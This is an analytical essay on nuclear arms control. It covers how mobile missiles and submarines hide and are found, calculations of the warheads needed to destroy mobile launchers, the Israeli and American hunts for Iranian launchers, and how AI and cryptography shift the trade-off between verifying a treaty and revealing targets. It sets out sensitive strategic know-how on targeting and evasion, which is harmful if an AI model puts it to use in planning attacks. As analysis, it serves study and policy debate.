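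Hiding missiles matters partly because hardened silos no longer protect them well. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of the 2017 article on counterforce, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. If each shot is independent, firing ten warheads at each silo would have left 39 per cent of the silos intact in 1985, while firing two at each would have left 1 per cent intact in 2017.

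Lieber and Press are more cautious. They accept that finding concealed forces, especially mobile ones, "remains a major challenge", but argue that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster processing are steadily making forces harder to hide. They conclude that a treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons reduces the number of targets an attacker must destroy, while the conventional weapons and sensors aimed at those targets keep improving. They expect countries behind in these technologies to resist cuts.

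History gives some reason to distrust confident claims that a weapon cannot be found. In the 1950s, many strategists at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, thought the United States could not locate the Soviet Union's air bases. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how American intelligence officers were meanwhile questioning more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and using their accounts to make detailed maps of military sites. Long and Green argue that outside experts later made the same mistake about mobile missiles and submarines, which the United States spent heavily to find by intercepting signals and listening underwater. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded.

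Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published a calculation for China's mobile missiles that anyone can check. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, began by supposing that the United States knew where every launcher was at the moment it fired:

1. A missile from an American submarine takes about 14 minutes to arrive. In that time a truck doing 40 km/h can travel about 9 km, so it is somewhere within a circle of that radius.
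2. At China's average road density at the time, the circle contained about 45 km of road.
3. A 100-kiloton warhead would destroy the truck anywhere along nearly 6 km of road.
4. The attacker therefore needs about eight warheads to cover all the places the truck might be.

The number of warheads needed falls to two at 20 km/h and rises to 40 at 90 km/h. All these numbers double in an area with a very dense road network. Li assumed that China would have about 20 such missiles, and concluded that the United States had more than enough warheads to destroy them all if it could locate them.

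Against a larger force of 100 launchers moving at 40 km/h, the attacker would need about 800 warheads on average roads and 1,600 on dense ones. The second figure exceeds New START's ceiling of 1,550, so a cap on the attacker's warheads can protect the other side's mobile missiles, a benefit missing from the exposure argument. Better sensing and faster missiles would weaken this protection, because the number of warheads needed rises with the square of the time since the last sighting. Pimpale mentions submarine missiles flown on a flattened path, which could cover 2,000 km in 10 minutes. Using 10 minutes instead of 14 in Li's formula cuts the requirement from eight warheads per launcher to about four.

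Li then asked whether the United States could locate the launchers in the first place, using a network of 21 radar satellites that the Pentagon was planning. A truck driving three metres from a row of three-storey buildings is hidden from any satellite less than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also cannot detect vehicles almost directly beneath it, so a satellite has to be between 51 and 70 degrees above the horizon to find the truck. Li estimated the chance of detection at about one in four on such a road, and close to zero on a road with tall trees on both sides. The radar's moving-target mode would not detect a launcher that stopped or slowed to walking pace. Li advised China to move its missiles occasionally in peacetime, in bad weather and along sheltered roads, and judged that neither country could be sure of the outcome.

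The Pentagon never built that network, and a larger one would do better because some satellite would be at a favourable angle more often. Thomas MacDonald's *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, combined simulations of different constellations with a model of how an attacker would spread warheads over the area where a launcher might be. MacDonald found that tracking would take at least 50 satellites and cost on the order of a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that defenders had several countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to undermine mobile missiles.

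Small commercial satellites have since lowered the cost of radar coverage, but by less than the price of each satellite suggests. Fetter and Sankaran report that the Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, whereas a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office implied about $1 billion for each additional military one. But the small satellites each cover about a hundredth as much ground per orbit. A hundred of them would cost $500 million to $1 billion before launch, so the same coverage would be at most half the price, ignoring inflation. Their main advantage is that a hundred satellites can observe the same place far more often than one can.

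### Will AI make the search affordable?

Pimpale argues that costs like those MacDonald estimates could fall sharply. He thinks disarming a rival has always been physically possible but too expensive, and he expects AI to cut the cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. If he is right, a country with a large lead in AI could build the satellites in MacDonald's estimate for a few tens of billions of dollars, while its rival would still pay the old prices.

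Pimpale's evidence comes partly from the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and overheads such as finance and legal work another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made all of that free, the companies would still have production costs, so their total spending would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production to become three to five times cheaper, but Pimpale says his forecast does not rely on better robots.

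He argues for a tenfold fall in cost on the grounds that much of a component's price covers engineering and testing rather than materials. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold fall is therefore conceivable, but the company accounts alone aren't enough to support it.

A larger difficulty is that Pimpale mostly compares the attacker's costs with the cost of another silo, submarine or mobile launcher. A country behind in AI may well lose on that comparison, but Lalwani lists much cheaper options. The defender can hang netting over roads, park under bridges and in tunnels, and build decoys that look and behave like launchers. Winter-Levy adds that driving faster helps, which fits Li's formula, and none of these measures requires the defender to have good AI.

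Decoys are especially a problem for an attacker with a limited number of warheads. If an attacker has 300 warheads and can see every vehicle, it can aim three warheads at each of 100 launchers and should destroy nearly all of them. If the defender adds 400 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from launchers, the attacker has enough warheads to target only 300 of the 500 vehicles. On average, it would aim at 60 launchers and, if each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, destroy 54 and leave 46.

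Instead of building decoys, a country can disguise its missile launchers as ordinary vehicles. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the Soviet Union worked in the 1980s on a mobile missile whose launcher looked from the outside like an ordinary articulated lorry. Hundreds of thousands of real lorries would have served as its decoys.

AI may also help the side that is hiding its weapons. RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI can make military deception more effective. As Lonergan (2025) summarizes his view in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist expects AI to work as a "fog of war machine" that leaves commanders less sure of what they are seeing, so that deterrence holds. For example, Fetter and Sankaran write that generative AI could produce fake radio traffic that closely resembles the real thing, and that a defender could cheaply place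 hundreds of decoy transmitters around the country for each genuine one.

Pimpale could reply that decoys work best against an attacker who looks only occasionally. If satellites watch a launcher continuously from the moment it leaves its garage, a decoy that appears later won't fool the attacker. The defender would then have to make the satellites lose track of the launcher, for instance by driving it into a tunnel with two similar trucks so that the attacker can't tell which is which when all three come out. Whether AI favours the seeker therefore depends heavily on how continuous the surveillance is, and continuous surveillance of a country the size of Russia or China is expensive.

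### What the launcher hunts in Iran showed

Israel and the United States have recently hunted Iran's mobile missile launchers on a large scale. Iran's missiles carried conventional warheads, but its crews used the same basic tactic as Russian and Chinese crews, driving out of protected bases to fire and hide.

Israel said it had destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's total, by the fourth day of the June 2025 war. Long War Journal's *Israel targets Iranian ballistic missile launchers and infrastructure* (2025) noted that Iran was firing fewer missiles each night, which Israel attributed to its air campaign. Three days later, Israel claimed to have destroyed between half and two-thirds of the launchers, but Iran was still firing, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 19, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025).

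The second war began on 28 February 2026 with joint American and Israeli strikes. Jewish News' *Half of Iran's missile launchers destroyed in first 24 hours* quoted officials who said around 200 launchers were destroyed on the first day. By 11 March Israel's military chief, Eyal Zamir, was claiming that about two-thirds of Iran's launchers had been destroyed, as *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reported. If both claims are roughly right, the attackers destroyed perhaps 70 to 110 more launchers in the week and a half after the first day. The hunt probably slowed because the remaining launchers were better hidden, though some crews may have stayed underground.

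These numbers are impressive compared with the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition struggled badly to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Hvylya's *Israel Claims 300 Missile Launchers Destroyed* cites the analyst Hoffmann, who found that Iran's launches in 2026 were "significantly smaller in scale, and less coordinated" than in 2025. Hoffmann attributes this to the loss of launchers and disrupted command. The hunts therefore support Lieber and Press on the direction of change.

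They are much weaker evidence that anyone could disarm Russia or China. Israel controlled the air. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) stresses that Iran's air defences proved fragile and that air superiority was central to Israel's strategy. Aircraft could circle over western Iran for days, and a launcher crew that fired gave away its position. A nuclear attacker would have to find the launchers before they fired, deep inside a country whose air defences were still working. Even against Iran, distance and the country's size greatly complicated the campaign, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026).

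Many of the launchers may have been at known bases. Janes, the defence intelligence company, described strikes in 2025 on missile bases in mountain valleys, where Iran kept launchers in tunnels and bunkers. Near Kermanshah, the attackers destroyed three large sheds in which crews could raise missiles to the firing position. Bombing a shed at a known base shows that the attackers could strike accurately, not that they could find a truck in open country. The totals also do not separate AI's contribution from that of aircraft and agents on the ground.

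The attackers also disagreed about how many of Iran's launchers they had destroyed. In 2026 one senior Israeli source told The Jerusalem Post that the air force had destroyed or neutralised 75 per cent of about 470 launchers. Days later another put the figure at around 60 per cent, a difference of about 70 launchers. After five weeks of strikes, CNN reported that the American estimate of Iran's remaining launchers may have included some that bombing had buried but not destroyed. Even on the higher Israeli figure, Iran still had nearly 120 launchers, which would be a large second-strike force for a nuclear power.

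Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian bombers, sometimes mentioned alongside these hunts, is weak evidence about detection because the aircraft were standing at known airfields. It is better evidence about *k*. Ukraine smuggled the weapons deep into Russia before using them, which suggests that cheap weapons released nearby can destroy part of a nuclear force with almost no warning. Bombers that stay on the ground in a crisis therefore look less safe than they did, regardless of how AI develops.

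### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. The United States did this well during the Cold War. Sound slows down as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. This traps sound in a layer where it can travel hundreds of miles. The US Navy laid a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS to exploit this layer. SOSUS could not pinpoint a Soviet submarine, but it narrowed the area that American submarines and patrol aircraft had to search.

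Geography also made Soviet submarines easier to find. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the boats had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. American submarines intercepted them there and sometimes followed one for its whole patrol. Long and Green report that in 1970 alone American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet boats they were trailing.

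Those conditions have largely gone. Modern submarines are much quieter, commercial shipping has made the sea noisier, and Russian and Chinese submarines can operate closer to home, where their own forces can protect them. Machine learning might restore some of the lost ability to detect them by picking out faint engine sounds from the background noise, or by combining sonar with magnetic readings and satellite data. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) doubt that even AI far beyond today's would make submarines easy to find, because physical limits on how sound travels through churning water would remain.

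Pimpale hopes to avoid the sound problem by using satellites. He cites research showing that radar can detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface in certain conditions. He also suggests adding satellites that measure depth with pulses of light, which he says could find even stationary submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Fetter and Sankaran are sceptical about detecting wakes. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar might pick up in its highest-resolution mode, but that mode covers so little sea that the operator would already need to know where to look. A submarine travelling at five knots and a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable surface waves, and missile submarines on patrol have strong reasons to stay slow and deep.

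Magnetic detection is also limited by range. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive can detect it only ten times farther away. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that conventional sensors work at a few hundred metres against a well-treated hull, and that quantum sensors might reach a few kilometres, or 10 km at the theoretical limit. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within missile range of Russia. A sensor with a range of 5 km covers about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole area at once would take nearly four million sensors. Sweeping the area once a day would take about 10,000 drone aircraft flying continuously.

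Those figures assume that the searcher starts with no idea where the submarine is. A navy that detected each submarine as it left port and followed it with underwater drones would need far fewer machines, perhaps a few dozen per submarine if they worked in relays. This seems to be the most serious version of the threat. Pimpale regards drones as the only way to track a submarine once satellites have spotted it, and he expects AI to solve the problem of steering them without a human operator. Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough, since most underwater drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position, and the defender would be hunting for them near its own ports. Submarines can also use decoys that play recordings of the submarines' own sounds. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at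 least another 20 years.

Navies have so few missile submarines that an attacker is more likely to destroy all of those on patrol than a whole force of mobile launchers, if it has the same chance of destroying each target. An attacker with a 0.9 chance of sinking each of ten submarines on patrol has a 35 per cent chance of sinking them all, assuming the outcomes are independent. Against 100 mobile launchers, it would have about one chance in 40,000 of destroying them all. Britain normally keeps a single missile submarine at sea, so its chance of losing the whole patrolling force is the chance of losing that one boat. But Winter-Levy notes that one American-style submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, and an attacker that missed it would have gained very little.

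### Planning when nobody knows *d*

No government knows how likely its rival is to find its weapons, so cautious planners on each side assume the value that is worse for them. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the true value of *d* could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. A cautious attacker assumes 0.5, expects 55 launchers to survive, and does not attack, while a cautious defender assumes 0.9, expects 19 to survive, and asks for more launchers. That demand can make the treaty fail even though deterrence holds. Winter-Levy and Lalwani largely show that a first strike would be irrational, but this does not establish that AI leaves arms control unharmed.

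Defenders do not always reason this way. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing modelled Chinese retaliation after a Soviet attack in 1984 and after American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and judged it "far from assured" in all three cases. China nevertheless kept its arsenal small for decades. Under what Wu calls "first strike uncertainty", Beijing did not need to be sure that its missiles would survive, as long as Washington could not be sure of destroying them all. A government that thinks like this can accept a low limit on its arsenal even when its forces are fairly exposed.

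But Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, adds that the uncertainty must be high enough to deter. China's stockpile has roughly tripled since 2020, as one would expect if Beijing had decided that the uncertainty was no longer high enough, though other motives could also explain the buildup.

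## Does proof of compliance also help an attacker?

A government that relies on its rival's uncertainty reduces that uncertainty whenever it declares what weapons it has and where they are. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and build a formal model of bargaining around it. The model helps separate two effects of AI, one that makes treaties easier to negotiate and one that makes them harder.

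### A minimum and a maximum for openness

The model has two states. B could build a new weapon in secret, and A wants to stop it. Each round goes like this:

1. A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing, or else takes a costly action such as an invasion, sanctions or building more weapons of its own.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, for instance by admitting inspectors or reporting data.
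3. B accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to a war or an arms race.
4. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend money on the new weapon. The attempt may fail.
5. A receives a signal that sometimes misses cheating but never gives a false alarm. The signal catches more cheating if B is open.

Openness also puts B at risk, because what A learns about B's bases and weaknesses would help A in a war or an arms race.

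Without a deal, B arms and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a fight, not to hide its weapons programme, since A already expects one.

B's temptation to cheat determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that B gives up 2 points to attempt to cheat and has a one-in-five chance of producing a weapon that would leave it 70 points better off than having no deal. The expected gain is 0.2 × 70 − 2 = 12 points. If A finds out, B loses the benefits of the deal, which are worth 20 points. A finds out when the weapon appears, or when the attempt fails but monitoring detects it. If monitoring detects cheating with probability τ, the total chance of discovery is 0.2 + 0.8τ. B complies if 20 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) is at least 12, so τ must be at least 0.5. If A's own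 satellites and spies can detect cheating with at least that probability, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, in which B reveals nothing.

A's temptation to exploit what it learns limits how much inspection a deal can allow. Suppose A's satellites and spies would detect cheating only 30 per cent of the time, and a fight based on what they know would be worth 40 points to A. A can get at most 60 points from a deal, because B would rather expel the inspectors and arm than concede more. For each further ten percentage points of detection, B must reveal information that makes a fight worth 5 points more to A. At 70 per cent, a fight is worth 60 points to A, and above that A would rather use the information to fight than keep the deal.

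Any level of detection between 50 and 70 per cent therefore supports an agreement. If the same information were worth 20 points instead of 5, A would become too dangerous above 40 per cent, while B would still need to be watched at a level of at least 50 per cent. No level of detection would then satisfy both states, even though both would gain from a deal.

In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat. A could watch B closely enough to see any cheating at once, and could then respond at least as well as if it had never signed. Fear of cheating therefore can't by itself explain why there is no treaty. Something must also stop B from accepting enough monitoring.

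The result assumes both states know the odds and the stakes, but real governments do not, so B may fear and refuse monitoring that A would never have exploited. When both states could arm, as the United States and Russia can, the trade-off must be mild enough for each of them to accept monitoring.

### Iraq, the interwar navies and the superpowers

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing the inspectors who might have confirmed this. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to search palaces where he lived and question the office that both concealed Iraq's weapons programmes and ran his personal security. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Senior American officials took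 the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

The case shows that a government with nothing banned to hide may still refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also say that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. This claim is less certain because it depends on their view that Washington wanted to remove Saddam largely because of the weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance with the naval treaties without inspectors. Limits on air forces would have required visits to civilian factories, since a plant that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have seen how little war material it had in stock. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness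 of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The trade-off between proving compliance and revealing weakness can determine which weapons a treaty covers. New START fits this pattern, since it limited silos and submarines but not warheads in storage.

Coe and Vaynman compare similar Cold War proposals that had different outcomes. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing missile and bomber numbers, with inspectors to check. Moscow refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept Soviet inspectors either. A 1963 paper for the US disarmament agency had explained the Soviet worry that access to territory might reveal targets and help with a "counter-force strike". By the SALT I agreement in 1972, satellites had made inspectors unnecessary for some purposes. Because satellites could see silos and submarines,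 the negotiators limited those instead of the missiles themselves.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because its missiles travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American stealth and radar plants. The CIA recommended dropping inspections. Much of the difficulty concerned one Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had the same first stage but different-sized second stages. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure a missile's second stage through its closed canister. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

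The scanner is the best evidence that engineers can ease the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, and his advisers decided that the army was mostly hiding its own incompetence. Leaders who wanted an agreement may have persuaded themselves that the secrets mattered less. Egel and Vaynman accept that a government's view of how much secrecy it needs can change (*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, 2021). This makes the trade-off harder to separate from politics than the model suggests.

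### AI moves both limits

Vaynman, who applied this reasoning to AI, small satellites, drones and 3D printing, warns that better monitoring may also mean better spying. AI can count bombers in satellite images, so A can check more for itself and B needs to disclose less. But AI can also combine a base's declared contents with years of radio intercepts and photographs, which makes each disclosure more useful to an attacker.

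The invented example can show both effects. B's temptation is unchanged, so A still needs to detect cheating at least half the time.

| What AI has improved | Detection without B's help | Value to A of what B reveals for each further 10 points | Levels of detection that allow a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 5 | 50% to 70% |
| Data fusion | 30% | 20 | None |
| Data fusion and image analysis | 45% | 20 | 50% to 55% |
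| Data fusion and much better image analysis | 50% | 20 | B need not reveal anything |

Better image analysis can therefore make a deal possible again after better data fusion has ruled it out. But the table is too favourable to AI, because it assumes that a fight based only on A's own intelligence is still worth 40 points. Software that found B's launchers without any treaty would raise that figure. If it rose to 50 in the third row and nothing else changed, a deal would work only at exactly 50 per cent detection, and B would have no margin for error.

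Vaynman stresses the importance of whether a government can show that it controls what monitoring reveals, and this is harder with AI than it was with the factory scanner. Soviet engineers could examine the scanner and argue about the size of its images. Russia can't check what American software does with a photograph once the United States has it, and better software can extract more from the same photograph ten years later.

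### What New START's data gave away

How much this matters for nuclear limits depends on the kind of data shared. The two governments exchanged many kinds under New START, and some would have been much more useful than others to a military planner choosing targets.

| Data | What it helps prove | What a targeter gains | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo coordinates | Russia or the United States has no undeclared silos | Very little beyond satellite photographs | Decades |
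| Home bases of mobile launchers | Each base has the declared number of launchers | A place to start searching and a number to search for | Years for the base, hours for a launcher's position |
| Notifications of movement | Missiles travel only between declared sites | The route of a missile that is not ready to fire, and habits over time | Days or weeks for one notice, years for the habits |
| Warhead counts | The total is within 1,550 | Which missiles are most worth destroying | Until crews change the loading |
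| Telemetry | How a missile performs | Help in designing missile defences, but no locations | As long as that type of missile is in service |

The silo coordinates were of little use for aiming. According to *New START ABA*, the American government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, each side gave them only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 km, so rounding could put the listed position more than 900 metres from the silo. A warhead has to land within a few hundred metres to destroy a hardened silo. An attacker would take the position from a satellite image instead.

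A mobile launcher that left its declared base an hour ago at 40 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. Knowing the base's location would still help an attacker plan a surprise attack in peacetime, when many launchers may be in their garages. The attacker could also aim sensors at the base to detect launchers as they leave.

The movement notices covered missiles and launchers that were not deployed. Knowing that one missile is on a train is little help to someone planning a first strike, but several years of notices might show how often a regiment replaces its missiles or which repair plant serves it. Before machine learning, an analyst would have struggled to combine thousands of such notices with other intelligence. AI therefore raises the military value of old notices that no longer serve their original purpose.

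Knowing how many warheads each missile carries can help an attacker that is short of warheads. If a base had 18 silos, with six warheads on each of three missiles and one on each of the other 15, it would hold 33 warheads. An attacker that knew which missiles carried six could destroy 18 of the 33 by hitting only three silos. If it knew only the total, it would not know which silos to target. New START reduced this risk because its twice-yearly data exchanges gave warhead totals but not a count for each missile. Inspectors learned those counts only at the base they were visiting.

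Telemetry from missile tests reveals the most lasting secrets, but they are about the missile's design, not its location. Under SALT II, the Soviet Union encrypted test data it was supposed to share, which Egel and Vaynman count as a violation.

Under New START, the two sides also exchanged photographs of their weapons and held exhibitions where the other side could measure new types of missile and mobile launcher. The negotiators probably did not think of this data as sensitive in this way, but it provides correctly labelled examples for training recognition software. The examples remain useful until the owner changes how the launcher looks. Russia would lose less by supplying them than it might fear, since parades give everyone similar pictures.

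### Ways to reveal less

The US State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol*, part of the original START treaty, lists notices that governments could release to the public only after three months. The other government had already received them by then. Delaying the notices for the rival as well might protect information that goes stale quickly, but it would spoil their use in verification, because a satellite could no longer catch a missile leaving its factory. Delay would also do little to protect habits, because software could learn where crews like to hide almost as well from three-month-old records as from fresh ones.

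Aggregate figures give away less. *A New START Model for Transparency in Nuclear Disarmament*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), contains sample reports in the New START format for all five recognised nuclear powers, to show that each could make such a declaration. An attacker learns nothing about any particular base from a national total, but a verifier learns little from it either. If Russia declares only a national total and a satellite photographs 12 launchers at one garrison, nobody can say whether 12 is too many. Verifiers need figures broken down far enough that a photograph could show them to be false.

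Random sampling, as in New START's inspections, avoids some of this difficulty, because a government has to declare all its weapons honestly but doesn't have to expose every one to inspection. But under New START, the rival still received the full list before choosing what to inspect.

Cryptography can keep the list sealed. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a method for North Korea, which does not want to hand the United States a list of targets before it knows whether talks will succeed:

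1. North Korea divides its map into a grid of one-minute squares, which gives 151,200 grid points, and writes an entry for each. Most entries say that nothing is there.
2. It adds a long random number to each entry and puts the result through a hash function. This produces a short string of digits, a fingerprint, from which nobody can feasibly work out the entry. Without the random number, American analysts could test guesses until one matched.
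3. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains. It gives the United States only that one.
4. When it later reveals a site, it discloses the entry and 18 other fingerprints. American analysts repeat the calculation. If North Korea has changed the entry, the final result will not match.

The United States would learn about one site at a time and could still be sure that North Korea had fixed the whole list at the start. If American analysts suspected an undeclared site, they could give its coordinates and North Korea could prove whether the list included them. Each answer would confirm or rule out a location, so negotiators would have to limit the number of questions to keep the United States from gradually mapping the sites.

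The scheme suits fixed sites, but mobile weapons would need constant updates. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose a "passport" for each warhead, a chain of sealed records. Whenever the warhead moves, its owner adds a record and a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the move obeyed the treaty without disclosing where the warhead went. The system uses American and Russian hash functions together, so neither government has to trust the other's. Perry and Zhukov's team showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

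A valid proof shows that the records follow the rules, but not that they are true. A government could omit 50 warheads. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries already run inventory databases for their own use, and that keeping a second, false set would risk losing track of real weapons or being caught by foreign intelligence. That makes large frauds harder, but someone would still have to compare some records with physical warheads. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography*, a 2026 paper, addresses how to verify a warhead without exposing its design.

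A neutral inspectorate could in principle see everything and report only whether each side had complied. Coe and Vaynman mention this option, but Iraq's experience with the CIA shows why a government might not trust it. Sealed declarations combined with random sampling look more promising, because their protection does not depend on anyone keeping a secret. However, they would not protect telemetry, and a government still discloses the contents of every entry it opens.

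### Do satellites already show all this?

For fixed sites in the United States and Russia, the trade-off has largely stopped mattering, because rivals can photograph silos, garrisons and airfields with or without a treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that both countries shared the locations of their nuclear bases under three treaties and let each other's inspectors stand close to sensitive missiles and warheads, and it concludes that the security concerns were manageable. In Coe and Vaynman's model, too, B's openness is dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what A already knows.

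A declaration can be useful for verification even when it gives American intelligence no new information. If a satellite finds 103 launchers, that is evidence of a violation only if Russia has said that it has 100, because the United States then has a declared figure to compare with its own count.

The objection is weaker for mobile launchers, because a declared total lets an attacker measure how good its search is. Suppose American software identifies 80 different Russian launchers over several months. Without a declaration, analysts can't tell whether they have found 80 out of 82 or 80 out of 160. If Russia has credibly declared 100, they know that 20 are missing, and they can see whether the next version of the software finds them. This removes some of the doubt that makes a cautious attacker hold back.

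Declaring a total number of launchers could also help the defender. An attacker that had found 80 launchers and thought it had nearly all of them would learn from a much higher declared total that a first strike was likely to fail. Even the share it had found would overstate its chances, since a first strike would have to locate all the launchers at once. Declaring a total is therefore safest for a country whose rival is still missing many of its launchers. China has never published such a total, so it would give up more secrecy than Russia, which declared its launchers for years.

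Satellites cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone, so either a treaty would have to make each side reveal new information, or the two sides would have to agree on a number without inspecting the missiles.

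## Can launchers and warheads be counted without inspectors?

Satellites cannot count the warheads under nose cones or the many others in storage. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads, with about 1,800 on missiles or at bomber bases and the other 2,600 apparently in storage. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, by the same team, estimates the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,770 are deployed. A satellite photograph can show a storage site's bunkers, fences and loading bays, but not whether the bunkers are full or empty.

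Most of Russia's stored warheads are for short-range weapons, and Kristensen and colleagues have little confidence in their estimate of about 1,794. Nearly every Russian launcher for these weapons can also fire conventional missiles. Russia has fired Iskander and Kalibr missiles with conventional warheads throughout the war in Ukraine, so an analyst who sees a launcher can infer little about whether a nuclear warhead is assigned to it. Assuming one for every launcher would probably overstate the total. The American government has for years given an estimate of 1,000 to 2,000.

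The Oreshnik creates the same problem at a longer range. Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that it can deliver several warheads, nuclear or conventional. They also estimate that China has more land-based ICBM launchers than Russia or the United States, but that at most about 34 of its 620 warheads are deployed. A rule that assigned one warhead to each Chinese launcher would therefore count as deployed hundreds of warheads that China keeps in storage.

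Two new Russian weapons, the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo, have no counting rule. Russia tested the nuclear-powered Burevestnik, also known as Skyfall, in October 2025 and claimed that it flew 14,000 km in about 15 hours. Kristensen and Korda think the missile is probably several years from deployment, so analysts do not yet know what an operational launch site would look like. Satellites could count the submarines built to carry the Poseidon, but not the torpedoes on board.

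### The same silos with more warheads

The United States deploys 400 Minuteman III missiles and keeps 450 silos for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Each missile has room for three warheads but carries one. An analyst with only satellite photographs of the silos could not tell whether the missiles carried 400 warheads or 1,200.

In practice, the United States does not have 1,200 warheads for these missiles. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that each missile can carry either one W87 warhead or up to three of an older type, the W78. The reserves would allow about 400 more warheads, for a total of about 800. Knox gives these figures for the whole American force:

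| American force | Launchers in use | Warheads deployed | Warheads available | Time needed to add the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 400 silos | 400 | 800 | Several years |
| Submarine missiles | 220 tubes | 970 | 1,920 | About six months |
| Heavy bombers | 43 aircraft | 300 | 780 | Weeks |

The bomber weapons could go by road from an underground store in Albuquerque, and a satellite might record only lorries. Adding warheads to the Minuteman force would be much more visible. To reach 800 warheads, crews would have to put three on each of 200 missiles. If this took four years, they would open about one silo a week, on top of normal maintenance. Analysts who had tracked silo visits for years might notice the increase.

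Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could raise its deployed total by up to 60 per cent on a similar timetable, with bombers taking hours or days, submarines months and land-based missiles several years.

The period since Russia stopped sharing data gives some idea of how well intelligence works without cooperation. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In January 2025 the State Department said it had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits during 2024. But it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times, and it could not determine whether Russia had complied. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect significant violations, which seems fair. The uncertainty about small violations would still be a problem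 for a president asking the Senate to approve a treaty with a limit of exactly 1,550.

### Opening silos and displaying warheads

Morić and Korda's plan would add cooperation to existing satellite monitoring. Several of its steps concern re-entry vehicles, the cone-shaped shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere.

| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
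| Count silos, submarines, bombers and launchers at their bases | Whether a country has more launchers than it declared | How many warheads they carry |
| Open silo doors and submarine hatches for a satellite | Whether a launcher appears to hold a missile | Whether the object is a real missile with warheads on it |
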